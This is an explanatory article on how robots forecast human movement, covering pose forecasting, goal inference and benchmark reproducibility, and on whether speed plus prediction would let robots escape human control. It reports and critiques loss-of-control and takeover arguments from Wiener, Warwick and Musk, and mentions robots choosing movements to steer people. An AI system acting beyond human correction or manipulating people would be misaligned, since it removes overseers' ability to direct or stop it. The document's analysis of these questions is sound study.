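# Could robots learn to anticipate human movements, and would people lose control of them?

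## What does the argument claim, and where does it come from?

Human motion prediction is a field of robotics and machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs improve from examples instead of following only hand-written rules. Researchers write programs that track a person's movement, usually with cameras, and estimate where their body will be a moment later. Engineers want these programs for robots that work beside people in factories, hospitals and homes, and for cars that share the street with pedestrians.

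The same ability has prompted worry, because a machine that predicts what a person is about to do and acts before they can respond would seem to leave them no chance to direct or stop it. This worry combines three separate things: reacting faster than a person, predicting what a person will do, and escaping a person's control. A robot could do any one of these without the others, and much of the argument depends on whether speed and prediction together really lead to escape.

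### A robot hands over a cup

Suppose a robot is handing a cup of tea to a person, who reaches for it. The reach takes 800 milliseconds. The robot's motors start to move 100 milliseconds after the camera image changes. This delay between an event and a machine's or person's response to it is called *latency*. The robot's arm then needs another 400 milliseconds to carry the cup to where the hand is.

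*Reaction* means responding to something that has already happened. A robot that only reacts waits until the hand has arrived, so the cup gets there at 800 + 100 + 400 = 1,300 milliseconds, after the person has held out an open hand for half a second. *Anticipation* means acting on a forecast of what a person will do before the person does it. For the cup to meet the hand at 800 milliseconds, the robot has to choose a meeting place 500 milliseconds earlier, when the hand has been moving for only 300. Those 500 milliseconds are the *prediction horizon*, or how far ahead the robot has to forecast. The horizon a robot needs equals its latency plus the travel time of its arm, so a slow robot has to predict further ahead than a quick one, although the worry treats prediction and speed as if they had the same source.

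The sum also shows why roboticists want robots to anticipate people, and their reasons are benign. A person working with a robot that only reacts has to stop, wait and work around it, while two people passing plates at a sink hardly pause. Anticipation can also make robots safer. A robot that forecasts an arm's path reasonably well can slow down or steer clear before the arm gets there, while one that only reacts begins to do so once the arm is already in the way.

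*Control* is the ability to decide what a machine does, correct it and stop it. The person with the cup controls the robot by asking for tea instead of coffee, telling it to hold the cup lower, or pressing a stop button.

A healthy adult takes roughly 200 to 250 milliseconds to press a button after a light comes on. Choosing among several responses takes longer, and a driver who has to brake for something unexpected commonly needs a second or more. A quarter of a second is a useful threshold because it is a generous estimate of human reaction time. If a machine leaves people less time than that, they can't respond. Say the robot swings the cup towards the person's sleeve, and the person sees the mistake the instant the arm starts. The arm's movement takes 400 milliseconds, and 250 of those pass before the person's muscles do anything. The remaining 150 might be enough to jerk the sleeve away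 but are hardly enough to find a stop button.

### The argument in steps

With these terms in hand, the argument runs as follows:

1. Robots will predict human movement ever better and ever further ahead.
2. Robots will also act faster than people can.
3. A person whom a machine both predicts and outpaces cannot direct, correct or stop that machine.
4. So people will lose control of robots.

Steps 1 and 2 are forecasts about engineering, and experiments provide direct evidence about them. For step 1, researchers record people moving, give a program the first part of a recording, and measure how far its prediction differs from what the person did next. For step 2, researchers measure latencies and test robots in contests against people, as with Sony's table tennis robot.

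Step 3 is a different sort of claim, and the argument depends mostly on it. Research on how well people supervise fast machines is relevant here, as is the question of whether predicting a person's movements takes away any of their means of stopping a machine. Any error in step 3 also affects step 4. Step 4 depends too on what counts as losing control, since definitions differ on how large the loss must be and whether people could reverse it. It also generalizes from one person and one machine to all robots.

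Step 3 has a weak reading and a strong one. On the weak reading, the person cannot stop a particular movement before it is over. That is often true, and it was true long before anyone trained a robot on human movement. An airbag, for example, inflates in a few hundredths of a second, too fast for a driver to stop it. On the strong reading, the person cannot direct, correct or stop the machine, now or later. The conclusion in step 4 needs the strong reading, but speed and foresight alone seem to support only the weak one. Nobody thinks drivers have lost control of their airbags, because engineers decided beforehand when an airbag fires, and a mechanic can disconnect it. The engineers' rules are an example of *advance limits*, which are bounds on speed, force, place or action that people set before a machine runs and that hold without a human response in the moment. Anyone who defends step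 3 has to explain why advance limits and later corrections would fail too.

### Wiener and Samuel in 1960

The part of the argument that concerns speed is at least as old as 1960. Norbert Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, attacked the comfortable assumption that a machine of human making must stay open to human interference at any time. He granted that people may be able, in principle, to understand any machine they build. But understanding takes time, and it may arrive long after the machine has finished its task. His illustration is a driver who responds to what the senses convey and stops the car, by which time the car may already have hit a wall. (At 100 kilometres an hour, a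 driver who needs a second and a half to brake covers about 42 metres first.)

Wiener's machine still has a working switch, but its supervisor lacks the information to know when to use it. Wiener compares the supervisor with a patient who has locomotor ataxia, whose muscles and motor nerves may be perfectly sound but who cannot stand up because no information comes back about the body's position. Similarly, when a machine handles its data faster than people can, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". His warning concerns action "so fast and irrevocable that we have not the data to intervene", so it does not cover action that is fast but easy to undo.

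On this account, correction fails when people need more time to notice, decide and act than they have before the harm becomes permanent. Rapid movement is one cause, but this can also happen when nothing moves faster than a person can react. Wiener also imagines a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on a mountain of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

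Wiener also covers prediction in the same article, in discussing games. A sensible chess player, he observes, plays against the habits shown in an opponent's record rather than against an ideal opponent. He says Nelson did this with the continental navies and Napoleon with the Austrian general Wurmser. A learning machine can likewise adjust its play using past games. The article contains both parts of the later worry, speed and prediction, but Wiener does not connect them. Learning an opponent's habits over many games is also very different from predicting where a hand will be half a second from now.

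Wiener's own conclusion was more conditional than step 4. He wrote that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. *The Virtuous Machine* (2018) treats this passage as an early description of what writers on AI ethics now call the value alignment problem. The problem is how to match the values that guide a machine's choice of goals to human values, which people can hardly spell out in full. In the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, Wiener agreed that machines might get the upper hand if people failed to take a realistic attitude, and located the danger in "intellectual laziness", which people can correct.

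Arthur Samuel of IBM had a particular reason to answer Wiener, because he had written the program that Wiener used as his main example of a learning machine. The program played checkers (draughts) and came to beat Samuel after 10 to 20 hours of practice, and so escaped, in Wiener's words, from his "completely effective control". Samuel's reply appeared in *Science* on 16 September 1960, and Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces its central passage. Samuel argues that a machine has no will and works no magic, and that, apart from the odd malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He holds that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or derive from the programmer's by rules the programmer laid down. Wiener had ascribed very nearly the same opinion to the man in the street and rejected it.

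Samuel seems to be right about control. A program that beats its author at checkers still runs only when he starts it and stops when he switches it off, so losing to it doesn't mean losing the ability to direct it. It is less clear whether he is right about originality. According to Samuel's own paper on the program, it started with the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of parameters, whose correct signs and weights nobody had specified. It learned to outplay him in 8 or 10 hours of machine time. He could correctly answer that he had supplied the procedure for finding the weights. But Wiener's complaint was that a person who supplies a procedure may not foresee what it will produce, and this applies equally to programs that learn to forecast human movement from recordings.

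The appeal to human intentions does not answer the argument about time. A machine with no will of its own, such as Wiener's car, can still finish acting before anyone intervenes. If anything, Samuel's premise makes the warning more pressing. When all of a machine's intentions come from a programmer who specified them in advance, any mistake in the specification will take full effect if the machine acts faster than people can correct it.

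Samuel did not change his mind. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, reported Samuel's view that machines will do nothing until people have shown them how to proceed, so man, "as the great originator", stays on top. Samuel acknowledged one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain that acts independently of its makers, but he thought building a reasonable copy of the brain was about as likely as every American having a coronary on the same night. Burck also reported a warning by David Johnson and Arthur Kobler that military computers would react so fast that the people nominally in charge would have no time to judge. Burck thought their case was one-sided because it rested on supposition rather than experience, but he accepted that it had a valid point.

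In March 1981, commenting on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) still called the fears "largely unjustified", though he credited computers with a million-fold speed advantage over the brain. He evidently saw no threat to control in the speed itself. He added that most people in the early 1950s, Wiener included, had failed to appreciate how hard it would be to connect computers to the real world, and he singled out the role of vision in even the most menial factory work. This bears on step 2, because a fast processor does not by itself make a fast robot. The machine still has to see the cup and move an arm that has weight.

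### Warwick, Musk and the sprinting robots

Kevin Warwick, then professor of cybernetics at Reading University in England, stated the conclusion most bluntly. In *March of the Machines* (1997), he argued that machines would become more intelligent than people, that a takeover was then all but inevitable, and that economic incentives and arms races were pushing towards ever more autonomy. In an article published the day after the book, he wrote that nobody could switch off the Internet, because it is too big and people depend on it too much, and that as it gains intelligence "we will ultimately lose control altogether". Unlike Wiener's example, in which the supervisor learns too late when to use the switch, Warwick's argument doesn't depend on reaction time. People could come to rely on a slow machine too much to switch it off, just as they could with a fast one.

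Reviewers were not persuaded. John Durant objected in the *New Statesman* that people use machines, not the other way round. V. I. Medvedev and A. A. Aldasheva pointed out in *Human Physiology* that people could set other machines against any that rebelled. This also partly answers step 3, since a machine guarding another machine does not have to wait a quarter of a second for a human to react. But it assumes that the guard stays under human direction, which Warwick would presumably have disputed.

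Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla, brought robots' physical speed into the discussion. In November 2017 Boston Dynamics released a video of its humanoid robot Atlas doing a backflip. *Elon Musk says backflipping robot is 'nothing'* (Sulleyman, 2017) reported that Musk dismissed the feat and predicted that within a few years the robot would move so fast that "you'll need a strobe light to see it". Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* reported that by August 2026 a humanoid robot, Tiangong Ultra, had run 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, compared with Bolt's human record of 9.58. The robot averaged about 11.6 metres a second, which is roughly a tenth faster than Bolt and easy to follow with the naked eye.

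Musk may not have meant the forecast literally. François Chollet, a machine learning engineer at Google, pointed out that Atlas was not an AI robot and took the remark to be about the progress of AI in general. Musk used the occasion to ask for public oversight of AI and robotics, like that of food, drugs, aircraft and cars. The investor Vinod Khosla replied that it was a little too early (GeekWire, 2017). Such regulation would be pointless if people were bound to lose control anyway, so Musk's position, like Wiener's, leaves room for people to make rules beforehand.

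In any case, a sprint is weak evidence for step 2. It measures how fast a robot runs down an empty lane, and a robot can do that very well while responding slowly, or not at all, to a person who steps in front of it. Popa (2026), in *A humanoid robot just beat Usain Bolt's 100m record*, reported that roboticists made a similar distinction during the Beijing games where the robot ran. In their view, a robot finds it much harder to fold laundry than to run fast along a track it already knows. Even stopping was difficult for the sprinters. On the opening day, they stopped by slamming into a cushion and falling over, and people then carried them off on stretchers, according to CBS News' *Chinese robot beats Usain Bolt's 100-meter sprint world record* (2026).

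## How does a robot predict what a person will do next?

Roboticists have two main ways to forecast a person's movements. *Pose forecasting* estimates where each joint will be over the next second or so. *Goal inference* uses the movement seen so far to estimate what the person is trying to reach or do. It can identify the cup a hand is heading for without estimating how the elbow will bend on the way.

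### From camera images to future poses

Prediction starts with camera images. A neural network, a program whose numerical settings come from training on examples, marks the shoulders, elbows, wrists and other landmarks in each image. One ordinary image shows the direction of a wrist but not its distance, so engineers add a second camera or a depth sensor to locate each landmark in three dimensions. This gives a *pose*, the positions of a person's joints at one moment. The number of joints varies with the task. Liu, Lin and Cui (2026), in *Adaptive Interaction Network for Human Motion Prediction During Human-Robot Collaboration*, used recordings with 11 upper-body joints for people working beside a kitchen robot and 21 joints for people walking around a four-legged one.

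Before a robot can predict a person's movements, it has to locate the person. This is easier in many experiments than in a real kitchen, where a teapot might hide the person's wrist and leave the robot to guess its position. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) tracked walkers about 235 times a second with infrared motion capture in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*. They noted that a more realistic setting would require other methods, such as lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

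A single pose doesn't show whether a hand is rising or falling, so the program also needs the poses that came just before it. For the four-legged robot, Liu and colleagues gave their network 60 frames, or two seconds of movement, and had it output the next 30. Each frame contains three coordinates for each of 21 joints, so the network takes in 3,780 numbers and outputs 1,890.

The program that turns one into the other is a sequence model, which takes an ordered series and produces its continuation. An autoregressive model predicts one pose, adds it to the history as if a camera had recorded it, and predicts the next, much as a chatbot produces text a word at a time. A parallel model outputs all the future poses at once. Tang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Motion Prediction via Continual Prior Compensation*, give the learning objective in a form that covers both:

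θ* = arg max P(future poses | past poses; θ)

Here θ stands for all the model's settings. Training searches for the settings θ* that make the recorded futures as probable as possible, given the recorded pasts. When a model predicts only one future, this usually means reducing the distance between the predicted and real joint positions. Liu and colleagues add a second term for velocity, the change in position from one frame to the next, so that training also penalises a forecast that has the hand in roughly the right place but moving the wrong way.

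Training a model to predict the far future can make its near forecasts worse. Tang and colleagues found that a model trained only on the near future predicted the second frame ahead better than one trained on the near and far future together. The far future varies so much more that fitting it dominates the training. Teaching the near future first and adding the far future later improved the far forecasts but made the near ones somewhat less accurate. Tang and colleagues therefore add the future in segments, and give a new segment less weight when learning it would erode what the model has already learned. Predicting better and predicting further ahead partly conflict, though step 1 of the argument treats predicting "ever better and ever further ahead" as one achievement.

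Predicting movement this way doesn't require a large computer. Liu and colleagues trained their network in about two hours on one graphics card. On a Jetson Nano, a small board that fits inside a robot, the network produces a forecast about every 33 milliseconds, which adds little delay to the robot's response.

Researchers score the forecasts by *mean joint error*, the average distance between predicted and actual joint positions, in millimetres. (Papers abbreviate it as MPJPE, for mean per joint position error.) For a pose with J joints it is:

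mean joint error = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_J) / J

where d₁ is the straight-line distance between the predicted and the actual position of the first joint, d₂ the same for the second, and so on. Researchers then average this over many recordings. The measure treats all joints alike, which can flatter a forecast. Suppose a program places 13 of 15 joints within 10 millimetres but misses both wrists by 200. The mean joint error is 530 / 15, or about 35 millimetres, which looks respectable, and the cup would still miss the hand by 20 centimetres. This is a realistic worry, since Liu and colleagues found that in their kitchen and factory recordings the arms do most of the moving while the hips stay nearly still.

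### Why a single best guess stalls

Suppose two cups stand on a table, each 60 centimetres from a person's hand and 60 centimetres from each other. Before the hand moves, the person is equally likely to reach for either cup, and a program has to predict one final position for the hand. If it predicts cup A, it is exactly right half the time and 60 centimetres off the other half. If it predicts the point midway between the cups, it is 30 centimetres off every time. The average error is 30 centimetres either way, so a program trained on plain distance gains nothing by choosing a cup. Programs are often trained on squared distance instead, which penalises large errors more heavily. The average squared error is 1,800 for a cup (half of 60²) and only 900 for the midpoint (30²), so the program learns to predict that the hand will go to an empty spot on the table.

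Chaudhry (2026), in *A semantic belief-state world model for 3D human motion prediction*, calls this averaging mean-pose collapse. Averaging can also freeze a forecast. If a person is equally likely to step left or right, the average of the two steps is no step. Many networks, including the one by Liu and colleagues, predict the change from the last observed pose, so when the possible changes cancel out, the forecast repeats that pose.

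Autoregressive models can also freeze because each forecast becomes the input for the next. If averaging makes every predicted step 10 percent shorter than the one before, then at 25 frames a second the predicted hand will slow to about 7 percent of its original speed after one second. Chaudhry describes the end point as a stable fixed point, a pose that the model returns unchanged and towards which nearby poses drift. Chaudhry's own model keeps a hidden running summary of the movement and mixes a random element into it at each step. This stops the forecast from settling on one pose, but randomness alone can't make the predicted movement correct.

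A more general solution is to have the model predict several futures, so that the hand reaches for cup A in some and cup B in others. Ozsoy, Doorenbos and Gall (2026) do this in *Multi-Person Human Motion Forecasting in Complex Scenes* with a diffusion model, the kind of program behind many image generators. They fill the future frames with random noise, keep the observed past fixed, and have the model remove the noise in stages until a plausible movement remains. Different noise leads to a different movement. Their model also uses the positions of nearby people and objects, because somebody walking towards a fridge will probably stop at it.

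Ma, Li and Liang (2026), in *Gaussian-Mixture Latent Flow for Stochastic 3D Human Motion Prediction*, also calculate how probable each predicted movement is. They argue that earlier models blend distinct behaviours, such as walking and sitting, because they generate every movement from a single bell curve of random numbers. Their model uses a mixture of several bell curves, fitted to patterns in the recordings without anyone labelling the movements. Every stage of the model can also run backwards, so they can compute a movement's probability under the model, which most earlier methods could only approximate.

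A robot can use these probabilities to plan a route. The planner that Fisac and colleagues built rejects any point on a route where the chance of hitting the person exceeds 1 percent. An averaged pose wouldn't help here, because it puts the person where nobody is going to be. But the chance of a collision is calculated from the model, so the 1 percent limit doesn't guarantee a bound on the forecast's error.

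### Working out which cup the person wants

Goal inference came to robotics partly from psychology. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, proposed that people read each other's intentions by assuming that others act more or less rationally, taking efficient routes to what they want, and then reasoning backwards from the route to the goal. In a fuller version, *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) showed people animated figures moving through simple mazes. They asked people to guess a figure's goal, both while it was moving and in hindsight, and to predict what it would do next. A model based on this reasoning gave answers close to people's, at least in these very simple scenes.

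Ziebart, Ratliff and colleagues (2009) applied similar reasoning to robots in *Planning-based Prediction for Pedestrians*. Their program learned from past walks what people tend to avoid in their surroundings, and used this to forecast where pedestrians would go, including places it had no recordings of.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, derived a version simple enough to work through by hand. They wanted a robot arm to help the person steering it, so the robot had to infer which object the person was after. If the cost of a movement is its length multiplied by a number b, their result becomes:

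P(goal | path) ∝ P(goal) × exp(−b × extra distance)

extra distance = path so far + distance left to the goal − direct distance from the start

P(goal) is the *prior*, the probability of the goal before the person moves. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to": the robot works out the right-hand side for every goal and divides each result by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The extra distance is the detour that the person has made if this really is the goal, assuming that the rest of the movement is as direct as possible. The longer the detour, the less likely the goal. (Strictly, the calculation should cover every route the person might take. Dragan and Srinivasa replace them with the cheapest one, which gives the exact answer for quadratic costs and an approximation for plain length.)

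In the earlier example of the two cups, with equal priors and b = 10 per metre, the hand moves 20 centimetres straight towards cup A. It has 40 centimetres left to go, so the extra distance for A is 20 + 40 − 60 = 0. The hand is now 52.9 centimetres from cup B, so the extra distance for B is 20 + 52.9 − 60 = 12.9 centimetres, or 0.129 metres. The weights are exp(0) = 1 for A and exp(−1.29) ≈ 0.275 for B, so the probability of A is 1 / 1.275, or about 0.78. After 40 centimetres, the extra distance for B is 32.9 centimetres and its weight is about 0.037, so the probability of A is about 0.96.

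In the handover, by contrast, the robot had to choose a meeting place 300 milliseconds into an 800-millisecond reach. If the hand speeds up and slows down smoothly, it covers only about 16.5 of its 60 centimetres in that time, and the formula gives cup A a probability of 0.73. Even if that probability is accurate, a robot that commits then will pick the wrong cup about one time in four. It could wait for better evidence, but then it would arrive late.

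The number b sets how heavily a detour counts against a goal. When b is 10 per metre, every additional 10 centimetres of detour cuts a goal's weight to about 37 percent of its previous value. With b = 1, the first 20 centimetres of movement would give cup A a probability of 0.53, close to even odds, while b = 50 would give it 0.998. Researchers traditionally call b the rationality coefficient. When b is zero, the person moves at random, and as b rises, the person comes closer to taking the best possible route every time. A brisk reach across a clear table therefore calls for a higher b than the movements of somebody who dawdles.

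*Modeling human intention inference in continuous 3D domains by inverse planning* (2021) includes simpler rules. One rates each target only by its present distance from the wrist, and another extends the hand's recent path in a straight line. With two equally distant cups, the distance rule gives the same answer as the formula, but the two disagree if cup B is moved to 30 centimetres from the starting point. After the hand moves 20 centimetres towards A, it is 40 centimetres from A and only 26.5 from B, so the distance rule favours B, with a probability of 0.79. The formula also uses the starting point. The hand is just 3.5 centimetres closer to B than when it started, whereas a direct reach for B would have brought it 20 centimetres closer, so the formula favours A, with a probability of 0.84. Dragan and Srinivasa deliberately tested this kind of case by always having their eight participants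 steer a robot towards the farther of two objects.

The formula is still in use, and it can also model how a person infers a robot's goal. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, treated the human as the observer and asked which robot movements would make the robot's goal clear. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) scores a robot's path by how clearly it reveals the goal, with path length as the cost and more credit for revealing the goal early. This matters for control because someone who sees early that the robot is going for the wrong cup has more time to stop it.

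Path length only roughly approximates what people minimise when they move. *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reconstructed human reaching movements much more accurately with cost functions that change during the movement than with fixed ones. People seem to weigh effort, smoothness and accuracy differently at different points in a reach. A straight line is a reasonable first guess for a hand crossing a clear table, but a curved path doesn't necessarily mean the person has changed their mind.

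### When the person wants neither cup

The probabilities add up to 1 across the goals on the robot's list, whether or not the person's real goal is among them. Suppose the person reaches for a light switch in the direction exactly opposite cup A. After 20 centimetres, the extra distance is 40 centimetres for A and 32.1 for B. The formula gives B a probability of 0.69 because its extra distance is smaller. If the person were reaching for a biscuit just behind cup A, the formula would wrongly give A a probability close to 1.

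One fix is to add "something else" to the list of goals and give it a fixed weight, such as the weight of a goal with 15 centimetres of extra distance. In the light-switch case, "something else" then has a probability of 0.79. However, the robot recognises ordinary reaches more slowly. After a person reaches 20 centimetres straight towards cup A, the probability that cup A is the goal is 0.67 instead of 0.78.

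Fisac and colleagues fixed the problem by letting b vary. They treat b as the robot's confidence in its model of the person, not as a measure of how rational the person is. After each observed movement, the robot updates the probabilities of about ten candidate values of b, favouring those that made the movement likely. As long as the person heads for a listed goal, high values are the most probable and the forecast stays narrow. When the person veers off, low values become the most probable. Because this version of the model predicts each step the person takes, a low b spreads the forecast across the whole room, including directions where no listed goal lies. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) takes the same approach with just one high and one low value.

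To test the method, Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and simulated a small quadcopter flying through the same space. In one set-up, the walkers stepped around a coffee spill that was missing from the robot's map. The robot with adjustable confidence almost always kept a safe distance from the walker and reached its destination sooner than versions with b fixed high or low. In another set-up, the walkers visited two listed goals and then headed for an unlisted one. All three versions kept about the same distance from the person, but the adjustable one finished several seconds sooner. The robot could therefore behave sensibly without a correct model of what the person wanted, as long as it could detect that its forecasts were failing.

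### People react to robots

The walkers in those simulations were recordings, so they could not respond to the quadcopter, and Fisac and colleagues explicitly assumed that the person does not react to the robot. But a real person reaching for cup A may well pull back or take cup B if a robot arm moves towards A. The case where people react matters more for the argument about control, because a person who tries to stop a robot is reacting to it.

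It also makes prediction circular, because the robot chooses its action using a forecast that depends on that action. Engineers can avoid this by having the robot consider several possible movements, forecast the person's response to each, and then choose one. Zhao, Huang and Song (2026), in *Chatting about Conditional Trajectory Prediction*, note that most methods for predicting people's paths leave out the robot's own motion. Their method produces a separate set of forecasts for each movement the robot might make. *CARE* (2026) applies the idea to robots that carry things under a person's guidance, and adds that the robot's actual movement has to match the one used in the forecast, since the person may respond differently to a different movement. Several robots create more combinations to consider, and *TRACER* (2026) points out that existing methods typically base the forecast on a single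 robot's path. A robot that compares people's responses in this way could also pick a movement because of the response it causes, and so steer people.

AINet, a network by Liu and colleagues, shows how much a pose forecast can improve when it includes information about the robot. The network has one branch for the person and one for the robot. Because a person and a robot have different joints, it converts both into a common format before relating their movements at two scales. The fine scale covers details such as a hand near a gripper, and the coarse scale covers whether the two are approaching, separating or giving way. The network weights the two scales according to the situation. It then predicts the overall path of the movement and fills in the individual joints.

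Liu and colleagues tested AINet on three sets of recordings, with and without the robot's motion as input. The errors below are averages over forecasts up to one second ahead.

| Recordings | Setting | Mean joint error, person's motion only | Mean joint error, person's and robot's motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoMaD | Robot arm in a kitchen | 27.9 mm | 27.3 mm |
| CHICO | Robot arm on an assembly line | 50.5 mm | 49.4 mm |
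| HARPER | Four-legged robot among people | 49.6 mm | 47.7 mm |

The improvement is between 2 and 4 percent, and some of it may not come from the robot's motion, because the version that used only the person's motion was also a simpler network. It lacked the parts that relate the two movements and balance their scales. Information about the robot doesn't help by itself. When Liu and colleagues gave it to an older network, IAFormer, the error on the assembly-line recordings rose from 56.5 to 72.2 millimetres.

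The gain was largest on HARPER, in which 17 people interacted with the robot in 15 ways, ten of them involving physical contact. Collisions remained hard to predict. For people who crashed into the robot while walking backwards, AINet's error one second ahead was 209 millimetres even when it was given the robot's motion, and an older and simpler network did slightly better, at 204. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that AINet is weak at predicting abrupt changes of movement. Another limitation is that AINet uses the robot's past motion but not its plans, so it cannot compare how a person would respond to two movements the robot might make next.

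Some people don't react to a robot, perhaps because they haven't noticed it. A robot that expects them to step aside may run into them. *Learning When to Adapt* (2026) presents a method that estimates whether nearby pedestrians are responding to the robot, taking into account that they may be swerving to avoid each other. Across several test scenarios, the estimate was right 84.8 percent of the time, compared with 72.2 percent for an earlier method. In crowds that ignored the robot, the new method wrongly concluded that a pedestrian was reacting 12.6 percent of the time, compared with 27.4 percent for the earlier one. The advantage was smaller on separate recordings of people near a moving robot, where the new method scored 73.0 percent and a tuned version of the earlier one scored 68.8, on a measure where guessing would score 50.

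## How far ahead can human movement be predicted?

The robot with the cup of tea had to choose where to meet the hand half a second before the hand got there. It is hard to tell from research papers whether a forecast is good enough for that, because most researchers who build a new model also choose how to test it. *Scriboora* (Bermuth, Poeppel and Reif, 2025) examined 21 published methods and retrained 17 of them under the same rules. It found that many published scores were unreliable, and that even the best forecasts lose accuracy quickly within the first second.

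### Faults in the published scores

Only five of the 21 methods reproduced their published results when Bermuth and colleagues trained them with the developers' released code. For four more, the developers' trained model matched the published score, but retraining produced a worse model.

Some published scores were wrong. A 2021 model called STSGCN had a published mean joint error of 75.6 millimetres for predictions one second ahead, far lower than its rivals' errors, but its developers' code calculated the error incorrectly. The corrected code gave 117 millimetres, which is worse than nearly all the rivals. A plot of the published scores by year would show a large advance in 2021 and no comparable advance since.

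Several groups also seem to have overstated how far ahead they predicted. They counted 25 frames as one second, but the recordings probably ran at 30 frames a second, so the forecasts would have reached only 833 milliseconds. Differences in units also make results hard to compare. Five papers tested the same model on supposedly the same recordings and reported its error one second ahead as 0.79, 148, 0.46, 9.6 and 89.

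### From 40 milliseconds to three seconds

For their main test, Bermuth and colleagues used Human3.6M, a set of recordings in which seven actors perform 15 everyday activities such as walking, eating and talking on the phone. Each model received the positions of 13 joints over two seconds and had to predict their positions over the next second. The score covered both posture and movement across the room, so a model that predicted the right posture in the wrong place would score badly.

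They also tested some very crude methods for comparison. Predicting that the person will stay in the last observed pose gives a mean joint error of 301 millimetres after one second. Ridge regression, a statistical method that predicts each future coordinate as a weighted sum of past ones, reduces the error to 185 millimetres. The best model, MotionConformer, which Bermuth and colleagues adapted from a speech recognition network, reduces it to 143. Ridge regression therefore achieves almost three-quarters of the best model's reduction in error. One specialised network from 2023 had an error of 301 millimetres, the same as predicting no movement.

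The table shows how the error, in millimetres, grows as predictions reach further ahead. The second set of recordings, CMU-MoCap, contains different movements, so its figures don't continue directly from those for Human3.6M.

| Horizon | Recordings | Freezing the last pose | Ridge regression | MotionConformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 ms | Human3.6M | – | – | 4 |
| 400 ms | Human3.6M | – | – | 52 |
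| 1 s | Human3.6M | 301 | 185 | 143 |
| 1 s | CMU-MoCap | 356 | 276 | 211 |
| 2 s | CMU-MoCap | 562 | 507 | 351 |
| 3 s | CMU-MoCap | 706 | 692 | 462 |

The figures for 40 and 400 milliseconds come from a version of MotionConformer trained only on other recordings. Its error at one second was 149 millimetres, so it worked well on people who were not in its training data.

After three seconds, the best forecast is off by nearly half a metre, and regression is barely more accurate than assuming that people freeze in place. Assuming that they keep moving as they last moved is much worse, with an error of 1.198 metres, because people stop and turn round.

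A robot needs to forecast a person's movement about a quarter of a second ahead to finish an action before the person can respond. Interpolating between the figures for 40 and 400 milliseconds gives an error of roughly 3 centimetres at that range. For the half second in the handover, the error is about 7 centimetres. A robot can therefore act before a person can respond while using only the fairly accurate part of the forecast, so the poor results at three seconds offer little reassurance to someone standing next to it.

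However, these are averages over all joints and activities. One second ahead, MotionConformer's error was about 215 millimetres for the wrists and 104 for the hips, which is a problem for a robot that has to find a hand. The error varied even more between activities. It was 63 millimetres for people sitting and 235 for people greeting someone.

A robot whose forecasts are usually right to within a few centimetres may still be badly wrong about a person who suddenly pulls away, and an average error doesn't show this. Bermuth and colleagues take a limb speed of 2 metres a second from ISO 13855, a machine safety standard. At that speed, a hand can travel 50 centimetres in a quarter of a second, many times the average error.

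The time needed to compute a forecast uses up part of its horizon. Bermuth and colleagues adjust for this by assuming that error grows in proportion to time over short intervals:

adjusted error = error × (1 + computing time / horizon)

One model in their test took a sixth of a second to produce each forecast, and this delay raised its error at one second from 197 to 230 millimetres. MotionConformer took about a millisecond on a recent graphics card, so its error hardly changed. The model in *Long-Term Prediction of Local and Global Human Motion with Occlusion Recovery* (Yang, Heutger and colleagues, 2026) took about 250 milliseconds on older graphics cards, so a quarter of a one-second forecast has already passed by the time the forecast is ready.

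### When the robot has only cameras

The results so far depend on motion capture, which locates joints very precisely but isn't practical for pedestrians or most factory workers. Bermuth and colleagues tested forecasting without it, using a program that estimates joint positions from several ordinary cameras. The program's estimates were off by 63 millimetres on average before any forecasting began.

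With these estimates as input, the error of the MotionConformer version trained on other recordings rose from 52 to 118 millimetres at 400 milliseconds, and from 149 to 228 at one second. Another model, EqMotion, had done almost as well on clean recordings, but its error at one second rose from 156 to 856 millimetres with camera input, far worse than freezing. A model that does well in the laboratory may therefore fail to produce a usable forecast in a kitchen.

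Earlier researchers tested the effect of noise by adding random errors to the joint positions. Random errors largely cancel out over many frames, but a camera system's errors often don't. The system may, for example, make a forearm too short in every frame.

Training on camera data recovered much of the lost accuracy. Bermuth and colleagues trained MotionConformer further on just under two hours of poses estimated from the cameras, without any motion capture, and its error at one second fell from 228 to 177 millimetres. EqMotion's error also fell, to 185 millimetres, when they trained it from scratch on camera data. Both errors are still well above the 143 millimetres that MotionConformer reached with clean data.

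A robot in use would have trouble measuring this remaining error. Without motion capture, it can only compare its forecast with the poses it later estimates from its own cameras. Measured that way, MotionConformer's error was 159 millimetres, but its forecasts were 177 millimetres from the person's real position. Engineers who set safety margins from the robot's own measurements would make them too small.

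The cameras in Human3.6M also surrounded the actors, whereas a robot often has a single view that furniture partly blocks. Yang and colleagues prepared their model for blocked views by hiding joints during training, sometimes a whole forearm for several frames. On recordings of people assembling gears, the error in predicted body pose one second ahead was 87.2 millimetres with this training and 87.8 without it. Learning to fill in missing joints therefore seems to have little effect on accuracy, at least when the gaps are short.

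### Is accuracy still rising fast?

Step 1 of the argument is that robots will predict people better and further ahead over time. The retest allows a rough check of this because it puts models from different years on the same scale. When predicting one second ahead on Human3.6M, the best model from 2020 had an error of 233 millimetres, the best from 2022 had 168, and the best from 2023 had 148. Progress nearly stopped after that. The best specialised models from 2024 and 2025 had errors of 158 and 150, and MotionConformer had an error of 143.

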